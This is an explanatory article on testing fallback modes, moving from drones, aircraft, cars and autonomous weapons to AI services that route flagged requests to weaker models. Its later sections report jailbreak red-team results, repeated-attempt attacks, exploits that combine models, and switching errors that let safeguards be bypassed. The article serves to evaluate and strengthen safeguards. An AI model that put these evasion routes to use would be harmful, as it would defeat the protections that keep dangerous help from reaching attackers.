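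Those safety precautions also limit what the drill can reveal. The operator chooses a clear field and a calm day, and the radio link works. The autopilot has had good satellite data until seconds before the landing, so a fault that depends on a long period without satellites would not appear. The operator can withhold the data earlier on some flights and vary the location and lighting, but still needs occasional tests with real radio noise.

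## How certification treats degraded modes

An airliner maker can't fly a billion test hours to show that a system almost never fails, so certifiers accept other evidence too. The maker works out what could go wrong (hazard analysis), follows design rules that limit the harm from any one fault, and tests the cases that look most dangerous. It then writes an argument, which engineers call an assurance case, for why the remaining risk is acceptable. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by staff of the US Department of Defense and two research organisations, defines an assurance case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular claim is true.

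The claim for the survey drone might be that if it loses satellite navigation over farmland in daylight, it lands within 5 metres of where it lost navigation at least 99% of the time. The maker would split this into smaller claims about detection, switching, camera navigation and landing, each with its own evidence. Jamming by cable could support the claim about detection, a proof could cover the trigger's counter, and 299 forced landings could support the claim about landing. A reviewer then looks for claims without evidence, and for anything that could make several claims false at once, such as a flat battery.

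The words "over farmland in daylight" limit the claim, so the argument does not cover a drone that loses its signal over a lake at dusk. Kapusta and colleagues likewise tie assurance to a system's defined scope. They add that small input changes can have chaotic effects on modern AI models, and that no theory guarantees how such models will behave. Testers therefore cannot cover every condition, and the assurance lasts only while somebody keeps monitoring and retesting the system.

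### Aviation's limits on failure

Aviation regulators set a limit for each failure according to the harm it could do. The FAA's 2024 guidance on airliner systems uses these averages:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, a little more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
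| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people on board | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failed systems caused about a tenth of them, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁹ for each.

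A fallback helps a maker meet these limits. Suppose normal navigation fails once per 10,000 flight hours, and losing the fallback as well would be hazardous. The fallback may then fail at most once in 1,000 demands, because 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷. A maker could support that failure rate with 2,995 trials without a failure, provided the trials include the causes that might disable both systems.

Hazard analysis also covers the ways each function could fail. For a navigation system, it lists losing the position separately from giving a wrong position without warning, which is often more serious. Jamming typically causes the first failure and spoofing the second, so the analysis can show that a backup for lost signals doesn't protect against false ones.

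Two design rules matter especially for backups. First, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the maker thinks it is. Second, the FAA's 2024 rule covers pairs of failures that would be catastrophic together, where one could stay hidden for more than one flight. The maker must show that further protection is impractical, that the chance of the hidden failure being present is at most one in 1,000, and that once it is present, the chance of the other failure is at most 10⁻⁵ per hour. The overall limit of 10⁻⁹ still applies.

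If the rule covered the survey drone's camera connector, which develops a hidden fault about once in 100,000 hours, the operator would have to check it every 100 hours to keep the chance of a hidden fault below one in 1,000 until the next check. The monthly check in the earlier example, every 730 hours, would be too infrequent.

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic and 26 for software whose failure would be minor, covering areas such as requirements, reviews and tests. It does not assign software a failure rate, because testing can't measure one as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour. For the most critical software, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the drone's rule is to land when link and position are both lost, or when the battery is low, testing four of the eight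 possible combinations of these three conditions is enough.

Such tests can show that the code does not match its specification, but not that the specification is wrong. Ariane 5's inertial reference units, for example, shut down after a software error as their engineers had specified.

### Why attack has its own standards

The probabilities in a safety assessment describe chance events, such as lightning strikes, not an attacker's choices. European guidance on airliner safety assessments therefore excludes sabotage from the outside events it covers.

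Aircraft makers handle deliberate electronic attack under separate standards, chiefly DO-326A and its European equivalent, ED-202A. The makers list the ways an attacker could reach the aircraft's systems, judge how serious the result would be, add protection, and have testers try to defeat it. These standards cover forged data but exclude electromagnetic jamming. In the safety assessment, makers can still treat jamming as a loss of the navigation service, whatever its cause, but this doesn't account for an attacker choosing when to jam.

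Separate safety and security reviews can both miss a danger that involves both fields. Kapusta and colleagues describe a security team that looks only for familiar software weaknesses, while a safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable. Neither notices that false sensor data could make the robot move dangerously. A drone maker could avoid this by giving both teams the same assurance case and asking the security team to attack each claim in it.

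Interference with satellite navigation has made this gap more pressing. The airline association IATA reports that the rate of GPS signal loss rose by 220% between 2021 and 2024. In June 2025, IATA and the European regulator EASA published a joint plan that called for standard radio calls to report interference, tighter controls on jammers, fewer false terrain warnings and equipment that recovers quickly after an attack. The plan also called for a minimum network of traditional ground beacons as a backup.

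Much of what regulators have issued is advice. EASA's safety bulletins on interference make non-binding recommendations, and the FAA's resource guide, updated in 2026, is also guidance. These documents help crews recognise interference and fall back to other instruments, but they don't require a maker to demonstrate the fallback under real jamming. Ground beacons are useful because they don't depend on satellites, but only if the aircraft still carries a working receiver.

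### Road vehicles and the minimal risk condition

A car can usually stop, so road standards describe the end state of a fallback more simply than aviation standards do. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip should not continue. The car may stop in its lane or leave traffic first. A person must be ready to take over a car with conditional automation, but a car with high automation has to reach the minimal risk condition by itself.

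UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, sets out the sequence for the first kind of car. When the system can't continue, it asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre no sooner than ten seconds after the request, unless a severe failure requires earlier action. It slows down in its lane, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². At 25 m/s (90 km/h), that takes at least six seconds and 78 metres, on top of the 250 metres the car covers during the ten-second wait. The fallback therefore needs working sensors and brakes for 328 metres after the takeover request.

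ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in car electronics, grades each hazard from A to D by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in the relevant situation and how easily a driver could control it. At the system level, the standard recommends fault injection for all four grades and strongly recommends it for C and D. For grade D, it also calls for makers to show that at least 90% of the hardware faults that could lie hidden are harmless or noticeable. Unlike an aviation probability limit, this percentage does not depend on how often the fallback is needed.

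Other standards cover dangers that do not come from a fault. ISO 26262 applies if a camera breaks, but ISO 21448 applies if a working camera fails to pick out a pedestrian against low sun. If somebody blinds the camera with a laser, ISO/SAE 21434 on cybersecurity may apply. The car needs the same fallback in each case, so a maker should compare the three sets of tests to make sure they all include the switch to the fallback and the stop.

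A wider draft UN regulation on automated driving relies less on prescribed test manoeuvres. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the body that adopts vehicle rules, with a vote planned for June. Under the draft, manufacturers present a safety case and show that they have a safety management system. Authorities audit both, test the car on tracks and real roads, and receive reports on its performance in service. This approach suits fallbacks that no fixed list of tests could cover, but it depends heavily on whether auditors can find what the manufacturer left out.

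### When pulling over was the wrong fallback

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too, and she ended up underneath it. It stopped, then began to pull over, dragging her about six metres at up to 12 km/h before stopping again.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the crash for Cruise, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. They found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, for which its rule was to pull over out of traffic. The woman's legs were in a side camera's view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify them as a person.

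The taxi performed the manoeuvre its rule required, so it would have passed a test that disabled a sensor and checked whether it reached the kerb. But it selected the wrong fallback because it had misidentified what had just happened.

The same action can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another:

| Situation | If the car stops where it is | If the car moves out of the way |
|---|---|---|
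| A sensor fails in fast traffic | Another vehicle may hit it from behind | Usually safer, if the car can still check the next lane |
| The computer develops a fault on a railway crossing | A train may hit it | Safer, as long as it clears the tracks |
| A person may be under the car | Usually the safest choice | It may drag the person |
| An ambulance needs to pass | It may delay the ambulance | Safer, if there is room |

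Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed their software so that they would stay still after a crash like this one. In the recall filing, it estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might otherwise happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher rate, a tester would need to drive about 30 million ordinary miles for a 95% chance of encountering such a crash. A hazard analysis covering what might be under or around the car before each fallback could have led to a track test with a dummy on the first day.

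A rule to stay still after every crash would have its own drawbacks, because stationary cars can block emergency vehicles, as Waymo's taxis did during the San Francisco blackout. A better rule might require the car to stay still and call for help if it can't rule out a person underneath, and to move only after somebody has checked. That rule would need enough staff at the remote assistance centre to answer.

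### Defence rules on autonomous weapons

Military certifiers have to include attackers in the safety case. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, lists jamming, spoofing, decoys and degraded communications among the causes of failure, alongside coding errors and human mistakes. It requires tests in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. Its standards are "sufficient confidence" and "acceptable levels" of risk, with no figure like aviation's 10⁻⁹, and it makes the department's research office responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

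The directive also requires a fallback for weapons that can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits their commander intended. They must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing, and jamming can make the second option impossible. According to the directive, reducing failures to an acceptable level does not mean never attacking a target. A weapon that ended its attack at every brief loss of signal would avoid one kind of error but be of little use.

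The directive treats later changes to a system's operating states differently from changes to the transitions between them. An operating state is the system's status, such as normal flight or landing, and a state transition matrix records which states the system can move between. After initial operational testing, testers check that software changes have not weakened critical safety features and look for new operating states. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, can then require extra tests for each new or revised state. If the transition matrix changes, the whole system may need new operational tests.

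Suppose an armed patrol drone has four states: normal patrol, camera navigation, return and landing. There are 4 × 3 = 12 possible transitions between them. A fifth state adds up to eight more, so testing only the new state would miss most of what has changed. An update may also add only a transition, such as letting the drone resume its patrol when satellite signals return. This changes one entry in the matrix, but it may give a spoofer a way to end the fallback. A transition also caused the crash of the ArduPilot drone that tried to fly home from two metres above the ground, although landing and flying home each worked in other conditions.

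The directive leaves DOT&E to decide whether such a change needs a full retest. This avoids months of tests after a trivial correction, but makers cannot assume that one rule applies to every update. The directive also does not cover unarmed craft, so it would not apply to a military version of the survey drone that only took photographs.

A weapon's fallback can also give it more freedom than its normal mode. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains that most uncrewed systems depend on a continuous link to an operator, and that many fall or drift off course without it. One remedy is to let the weapon choose its own targets when the link fails. The directive treats a weapon with such a mode as autonomous even if an operator normally selects its targets. Senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development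 and again before fielding, unless it qualifies for an exemption, such as one for certain defensive systems. It also needs a new review if the expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those in the earlier approval. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in urgent cases.

### The Pentagon's testing manuals

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (Manual 5000.101, 2024) sets out procedures for applying this policy to systems that use AI. Test plans must include modelling and simulation of rare or dangerous conditions. Testers must also connect the live system to simulations, for example by simulating jamming during real flights, so that they can safely explore its failures and its performance in degraded states.

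The manual requires testers to check that the simulated environment faithfully represents the system and its surroundings. It also calls for a set of test data that the developers never see, including erroneous inputs and conditions unlike those in the training data. This prevents developers from tuning a fallback's trigger to the recorded attacks used in the test. Once the system is in service, test organisations must support automatic alerts and ways to disengage the system or return it to an earlier version or a safer mode.

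Rolling back to an earlier version helps when an update causes the problem, but it may not help against jamming, because the earlier version could have the same weakness. Testers should therefore check the rollback and the safer mode separately, under the conditions that would lead an operator to use them.

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because test procedures for it are the most mature. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, or to generative AI. An armed drone with a flight controller trained by reinforcement learning would still come under Directive 3000.09, but its testers could not rely on the manual's procedures. The Department of Defense intends to extend the manual when methods for these kinds of AI are ready.

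The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives non-binding advice on earlier tests, done during development. It warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often vague or impossible to test. "Land safely if jammed" would have this problem, but a tester could check "land within 5 metres of the point where the signal was lost, in winds of up to 10 metres per second".

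The guidebook also points out that when no operator is in continuous control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester. Its recommended methods include assurance cases, adversarial testing, tests of failure paths and mixed live and simulated trials. It warns that AI components whose workings testers cannot inspect may behave unpredictably in untested situations.

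### Directive 3000.09 under revision

On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by early September, followed by a review every year. According to CSIS, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, discussed how it should define autonomous weapons.

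That definition affects which fallbacks the directive covers. CSIS wants the definition to include software that selects targets and directs other weapons, as well as the drones and missiles that carry out the attack. A backup mode in the command software would then need the same kind of review as one on board a drone. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a defence bill would put some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its safety tests with Congress. The incident reports could provide evidence about rare failures that are unlikely to occur in a single test programme.

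### Runtime assurance

One method in the 2025 guidebook is runtime assurance, which allows a system to use a complex controller that nobody can fully verify. A separate monitor checks whether the controller is about to cause harm. If it is, a switch transfers control to a simple backup that engineers have verified. The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed an early form, called the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. ASTM later wrote a standard for using the method in aircraft.

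The proof relies on two sets of states. The safe set contains every state in which no harm has occurred, for example every position inside a drone's permitted area. The recoverable set is smaller and contains only the states from which the backup can keep the drone safe from then on. A drone 2 metres inside the boundary and flying towards it at full speed is in the safe set but not the recoverable set, because it can't stop in time. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup while the drone is still in the recoverable set.

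For a drone that flies straight towards the boundary at speed *v*, the monitor must switch when the distance left is no less than

*d* = *vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *e*

Here τ is the delay before the backup starts to brake, *a* is its braking rate and *e* is the largest error in the position estimate. At 10 m/s, with a half-second delay, braking of 4 m/s² and a position error of up to 2 metres, *d* is 5 + 12.5 + 2 = 19.5 metres. If the drone could speed up during the delay, the margin would have to be larger.

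Under these assumptions, engineers can prove that the drone never crosses the boundary, whatever the complex controller does. They don't need to know how that controller works, and the proof still holds after an update to it as long as the drone's speed and other limits stay the same. A new version may trigger the backup more often, though, so the operator should measure how often that happens.

The backup can work exactly as its engineers proved and still let the drone leave its permitted area if the proof's assumptions are false. If a strong tailwind reduces braking to 2.5 m/s², the drone needs 20 metres to brake instead of 12.5 and may stop up to 7.5 metres past the boundary. A false position can also put the drone outside. Park and Yoo calculated that a slow spoofing attack could move a drone 24 metres without setting off its trigger. If the monitor uses that false position, and the error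 makes the drone seem farther from the boundary than it is, the drone stops 22 metres outside its permitted area.

The remaining risk can be written as

harmful failures per hour ≤ (dangerous commands per hour) × (*p*_monitor + *p*_backup)

where *p*_monitor is the chance that the monitor misses a dangerous command or responds too late, and *p*_backup is the chance that the backup fails after the switch. Suppose the complex controller gives one dangerous command per 100 hours, and the monitor and the backup each fail on one such occasion in 1,000. The limit is then 0.01 × 0.002, or one harmful failure per 50,000 hours. As with any backup, testers have to measure both probabilities on the occasions when the controller really does go wrong.

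A proof of the backup can therefore remove one large group of tests, but it makes the tests of the monitor more important. For the survey drone, those tests should include slow spoofing, missing data and errors that begin just before the switch. The proof also needs to cover the return of control to the complex controller, because the drone may otherwise leave the recoverable set as soon as the backup disengages.

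### A rarely used mode with a real record

The F-16 fighter's automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, works on a similar principle, with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. The computer compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has almost no time left to avoid it, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. The pilot then takes back control.

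The US Air Force, NASA and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, developed the system over several decades. They required it first to do no harm, then to stay out of the pilot's way, and only then to prevent collisions. Staying out of the way ranks ahead of preventing collisions because fighter pilots often fly low and dive towards targets on purpose, and they would turn off a system that interrupted those manoeuvres.

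The flight tests therefore had to examine needless activations as well as successful recoveries. Test pilots flew towards the ground to find out how late a pilot would normally begin to pull up. The developers concluded that an automatic recovery would rarely be a nuisance if it started with about 1.5 seconds left. In a 30-degree dive at 250 m/s, an aircraft descends about 190 metres in that time. The errors in the map, the position estimate and the predicted pull-up all have to fit within that margin.

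Because this kind of system reacts to a stored map, testers can also raise the terrain in the software by, say, 1,000 metres. The aircraft then dives towards ground that isn't there, and the computer has to detect the danger, take control, recover and hand control back. If the recovery starts late, the aircraft still has spare height. Testers still need some runs near real terrain to check the map and the height sensors.

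The Air Force began installing the system on its F-16s in 2014. By the Air Force's figures, collisions with the ground had caused about a quarter of F-16 losses and three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. In 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system pulled the aircraft out of the dive that followed. By mid-2019, the developers credited it with saving eight pilots and seven aircraft.

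Those rescues are strong evidence that the system works in real emergencies, because flight recorders show how close each aircraft came to the ground. But even if the system never failed in that time, seven successes prove no more about its failure probability than seven clean trials at Jammertest would. A better estimate would combine the rescues with the flight tests and every ground collision since 2014 in which the system should have acted. Comparing crash rates before and after installation would also help, as long as the comparison adjusted for changes in training and missions.

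The rescues are also evidence only about the situations the system was built for. A fixed pull-up can't save an aircraft that has lost engine power or is already out of control, and a terrain map may omit a new radio mast. The rescues don't show how the system would perform if an enemy spoofed the aircraft's position, which could make it check the wrong part of its map for mountains.

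## Fallbacks between AI models and how to test them

Some AI services use an arrangement much like runtime assurance. A safety classifier, a separate AI system trained to recognise particular kinds of request, checks each request to a powerful model. If the request looks dangerous, a less capable model answers instead. The less capable model serves as the simple backup, although nobody has proved how it will behave.

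An AI service falls back to a weaker model because its stronger model might help someone build a weapon or break into a network, whereas a drone falls back because its normal mode has stopped working. The AI fallback has to withhold the stronger model's abilities from that person and still give everyone else a useful answer.

### How the switch works

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with fewer safeguards, for vetted organisations. At launch, Anthropic sent the requests that Fable's classifiers flagged to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. It has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2 and changed some of the routes. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* gives the current ones:

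| Flagged request | What happens |
|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as building malware | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology or chemistry that could serve research or weapons, such as virology | Opus 5 answers |
| Certain work on building frontier language models | Opus 5 answers |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Nothing answers, and there is no fallback |

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web pages, so text that the user didn't write can cause a switch. Anthropic's apps show a notice when this happens and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user changes back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

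Opus models have classifiers too. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes how Opus 5.5 falls back to Opus 5 for biology and to Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity. If Opus 4.8 blocks the request as well, the user gets no answer.

OpenAI introduced a similar fallback in February 2026 with its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, which handed some high-risk cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.2. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes two checks. A fast classifier picks out anything related to cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then assesses how dangerous it is.

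OpenAI changed the design for GPT-5.6, a later family of models. The stronger versions, Sol and Terra, pause while an extra check runs, then either continue or withhold the answer. Users may be able to retry with Luna, a faster and weaker version without the extra check, but OpenAI does not make that switch silently. If an account repeatedly sends risky requests, OpenAI can also temporarily run extra checks on everything it sends to Sol and Terra, with no fixed end date.

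### What the published figures measure

Most of the published figures come from the Fable 5 launch announcement, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, and OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3-Codex. Several of these figures concern jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to give answers its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests.

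| Model | Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Under 5% of sessions fell back at launch | How often the trigger fires for any reason |
| Fable 5 | Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in August 2026 | Mainly false triggers |
| Fable 5 | Over 1,000 hours of a bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak | Missed triggers under attack |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Red teams found six universal jailbreaks in 1,375 hours, and 132 other misses in 2,151 hours | Missed triggers under attack |
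| GPT-5.3-Codex | The reasoning check detected 77.8% of difficult prompts and 88.8% of difficult replies | Missed triggers on a fixed set of examples |
| Fable 5.1 | Behaviour was slightly worse with the fallback on, in about 720 simulated investigations | The whole system, including the weaker model's answers |

Nearly all of these figures concern detection. Neither company appears to have published an error rate for the switch itself or for the return to the stronger model.

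### A million sessions and ten attacks

Unlike the survey drone's rarely used fallback, a fallback between AI models may run thousands of times a day, yet it can still be almost untested against attackers.

Suppose an AI service handles a million sessions, of which 50,000 fall back and ten are attacks. The 50,000 fallbacks are good evidence that the notice appears, the weaker model has enough capacity and the answers arrive. They provide almost no evidence about attackers. If the classifier detected five of the ten attacks instead of all ten, the number of fallbacks would drop by five, to 49,995, while chance alone typically changes the total by about 200 from one batch of a million sessions to the next.

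Even if the company knew about all ten attacks and the classifier had detected every one, its miss rate could still be as high as about 26%. The company may not know about all ten, because an attack that the classifier misses can look like an ordinary session. Attacks are also hard to find among the flagged sessions, since only one in 5,000 is an attack. A reviewer who reads 100 a day would come across one about every 50 days.

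The August 2026 update to Fable's biology classifier shows why the two kinds of error need separate figures. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, including everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. It then rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. If 20,000 of the 50,000 fallbacks in the example had been about biology, 3,000 would remain. The cut would look the same whether the new classifier detected every biology attack or only half. Anthropic reports checking that the classifier still generally fires on harmful requests, but gives no miss rate. A company could run the same set of harmful requests through the old and new classifiers and publish both miss rates alongside the fall in fallbacks.

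### False triggers

Anthropic deliberately accepts many false triggers. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifier flags even though they are probably harmless. With a wide margin, an attacker who gets just past the classifier's boundary is likely to reach only harmless material.

A weakness reported in June led to a still wider margin. Amazon researchers had found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning of the weakness, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users on 12 June. Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it tests the repair but provides little evidence about other attacks.

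The share of false triggers depends on what the user does, much as the drone's failure rate depends on where it flies. Anthropic warns people who do cybersecurity work to expect high fallback rates. Its billing rules also show roughly which categories have the fewest false triggers. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, reasoning-extraction and language-model-development classifiers block before the model starts to answer. As of September 2026, these three categories, which don't include cybersecurity, had its lowest false-positive rates.

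Better classifiers can't remove all of these errors. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in some code, which could come from the code's owner or from a thief. If the owner and the thief send the same words, no threshold can separate them. Both companies therefore vet some users and give them fewer restrictions. The vetting becomes part of what triggers the fallback, so testers need to find out how often it admits the wrong person.

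### Missed triggers

OpenAI tested its reasoning check on deliberately difficult examples, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, so the results are not rates for ordinary traffic. The check missed 22.2% of the prompts and 11.2% of the replies that it should have flagged. A harmful exchange gets through only if the check misses both the prompt and the reply. That would happen 2.5% of the time if the two misses were independent, and 11.2% of the time if the check only missed replies to prompts it had also missed. A tester can find out which figure is closer by scoring whole exchanges instead of scoring prompts and replies separately. The fast classifier adds its own misses, because the reasoning check receives nothing that the fast classifier has passed as unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI set the fast classifier to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content.

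Red teams provide evidence about attackers who adapt, but hours of testing by different teams are hard to compare. OpenAI's testers found about one universal jailbreak every 230 hours. At that rate, the 1,000 hours of Anthropic's bug bounty would have produced about four, so Fable's safeguards were probably harder to defeat if the testers were equally skilled, which they may not have been. OpenAI noticed that its more skilled groups succeeded faster, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) needed only about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that UK AISI also made progress towards one for Fable 5 in a brief first test. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* accepts that somebody will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually.

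UK AISI's jailbreak succeeded on about 78% of prohibited requests, with up to 200 attempts at each. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.75%. A safeguard that stops more than 99% of individual attempts can therefore still fail against someone who keeps trying. So a tester should also measure how many flags an attacker sets off before succeeding, and whether the company restricts the account before then. OpenAI tracks flags by account, but its published red-team results cover only the reasoning check.

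Automated attacks are much cheaper than flights. A program could take a day or less to run the roughly 30,000 trials needed to rule out a failure rate of 0.01%. But the trials may not be independent, because a thousand rewordings of one attack may all succeed or fail together. To test Fable 5.1, Anthropic used an automated attacker that could send 400 messages per task and, when blocked, go back to an earlier point and try something else. A separate program checked whether the attacker had achieved its goal, so an answer that only looked dangerous did not count. Fable 5.1 did about as well as Fable 5.

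### Errors in switching

A correct detection is of little use if the software then mishandles the switch to the fallback model. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for developers who build on Anthropic's programming interface (API), lists several ways this can happen.

The API has no account-wide fallback setting, so every request must specify the fallback. Retry buttons and follow-up steps often build their own requests and can omit it. If one of those requests is flagged, the user gets a refusal, which prevents misuse but also leaves harmless requests unanswered. When several AI agents share a job, only the agent with the flagged request switches to the fallback model, so two models may finish the work.

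The classifier can also fire partway through an answer. In Anthropic's server-side fallback, the user keeps the text the stronger model has written, and the weaker model continues from there. Testers should therefore measure how much the stronger model writes before the classifier stops it, as they would measure how far a drone strays before its fallback starts. An interruption can also leave an instruction to another program incomplete.

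Developers can test all this safely with injected faults. They can force a flag on a harmless request before the first word of the reply, mid-sentence, during an instruction to another program, or in one of several agents. They then check which model answered, whether the notice appeared and whether any action ran twice. If an agent has just paid an invoice when the switch happens, the weaker model must not pay it again. Forced flags skip detection, so these tests don't show whether the system misses attacks.

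### The weaker model's answers

In several of the red-team tests, the system blocked flagged requests. OpenAI's testers worked with the reasoning check in blocking mode. In the cybersecurity evaluations Anthropic published at launch, Fable 5 made no progress, but it was also set to block flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8. These tests measure detection well, but they don't show what the weaker model would have written.

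Falling back to a weaker model adds safety only where that model lacks the dangerous ability. After the Amazon report, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 and models from other developers could identify the same software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified, so passing such a request to Opus 4.8 would add no protection unless Opus refused it. The fallback helps more when the models' abilities differ more. In a test of turning browser crashes into working attacks, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98% of 250 trials and Opus 5 in 52%. Opus 5 is too capable to be a harmless backup for such work, which may be why Anthropic sends cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8.

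A less capable model can also be worse behaved. Anthropic ran its standard audit of Fable 5.1 with all the classifiers and fallbacks switched on. One AI model played the user and tried to draw out bad behaviour, and another scored the result. The fallback caused small declines on several measures because the model that took over was less well aligned, meaning less reliable at acting as its developers intended. Anthropic points out that this model can also do less harm, and that scores this low mostly reflect a willingness to give slight help. The model playing the user invented the results of any tools, so the audit did not test a handover in the middle of real work on a computer.

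Testers also need to test the models together, because scoring each one separately would miss exploits that take more than one model. The red-teaming company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's safeguards and never got a working exploit from Fable alone. In four sessions, however, it got one with help from a less capable model, which supplied the critical steps.

A useful test of the fallback would give the same harmful requests to the stronger model without safeguards, the weaker model alone and the complete system. Suppose experts rate 60% of the stronger model's answers as dangerously useful, 10% of the weaker model's and 12% of the complete system's. If the classifier sends every request it flags to the weaker model, a miss rate of 4% would explain the 12%, because 0.04 × 60% + 0.96 × 10% = 12%. Most of the dangerous answers would then come from the weaker model,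 and even a perfect classifier would only lower the rate to 10%.

### Returning to the stronger model

Anthropic lets the user decide when to return to Fable. The 3DR Solo drone also stayed in its fallback until its pilot changed the mode. But the person using Fable may be the attacker, whereas a drone's pilot has no reason to help the jammer. Letting the user decide is therefore safe only if the classifier keeps working after the return. According to Anthropic, Fable may fall back again if the original request is still in the conversation. Testers could return to Fable after one, ten and a hundred messages and count how often the classifier fires again each time.

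OpenAI's extra account-level checks last for a period of time, and new risky activity extends it. This makes it harder for an attacker to wait out one flag and start again. But a security researcher whose ordinary work keeps triggering the classifier may face extra checks almost permanently, just as short pulses of jamming can keep a drone in its fallback mode. To measure this, testers could run simulated accounts with different mixes of harmless and prohibited requests and record how long each one stays under extra checks.

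### The dispute over hidden weakening

Fable 5 originally had one safeguard that deliberately weakened the model's own answers instead of switching models. It applied when a request seemed to concern the development of frontier language models. The original system card, in a passage preserved by Willison (2026), said this safeguard would "not be visible to the user". The methods, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, included changing the prompt and adjusting the model's internal signals. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

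Anthropic's reason was that Fable might speed up other developers who lacked adequate safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but the developers it worried about most were also the most willing to break them. Secrecy also helps any safeguard, because a visible notice gives an attacker feedback on every attempt.

Critics objected within hours of the launch on 9 June. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that they included AI safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage", and the researcher Nathan Lambert called it "appalling". Some critics feared it would hamper academic research, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The next day, Anthropic apologised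 for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguard visible. On 11 June, these requests began to fall back openly to an Opus model, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.

The critics were right about testing, whatever the motive. Users who get a notice by mistake can complain, and Anthropic asks for feedback to improve its classifiers. But if they get a weakened answer without a notice, they will probably conclude that the model is bad at the task, so false triggers go unreported and the 0.03% remains the company's own estimate.

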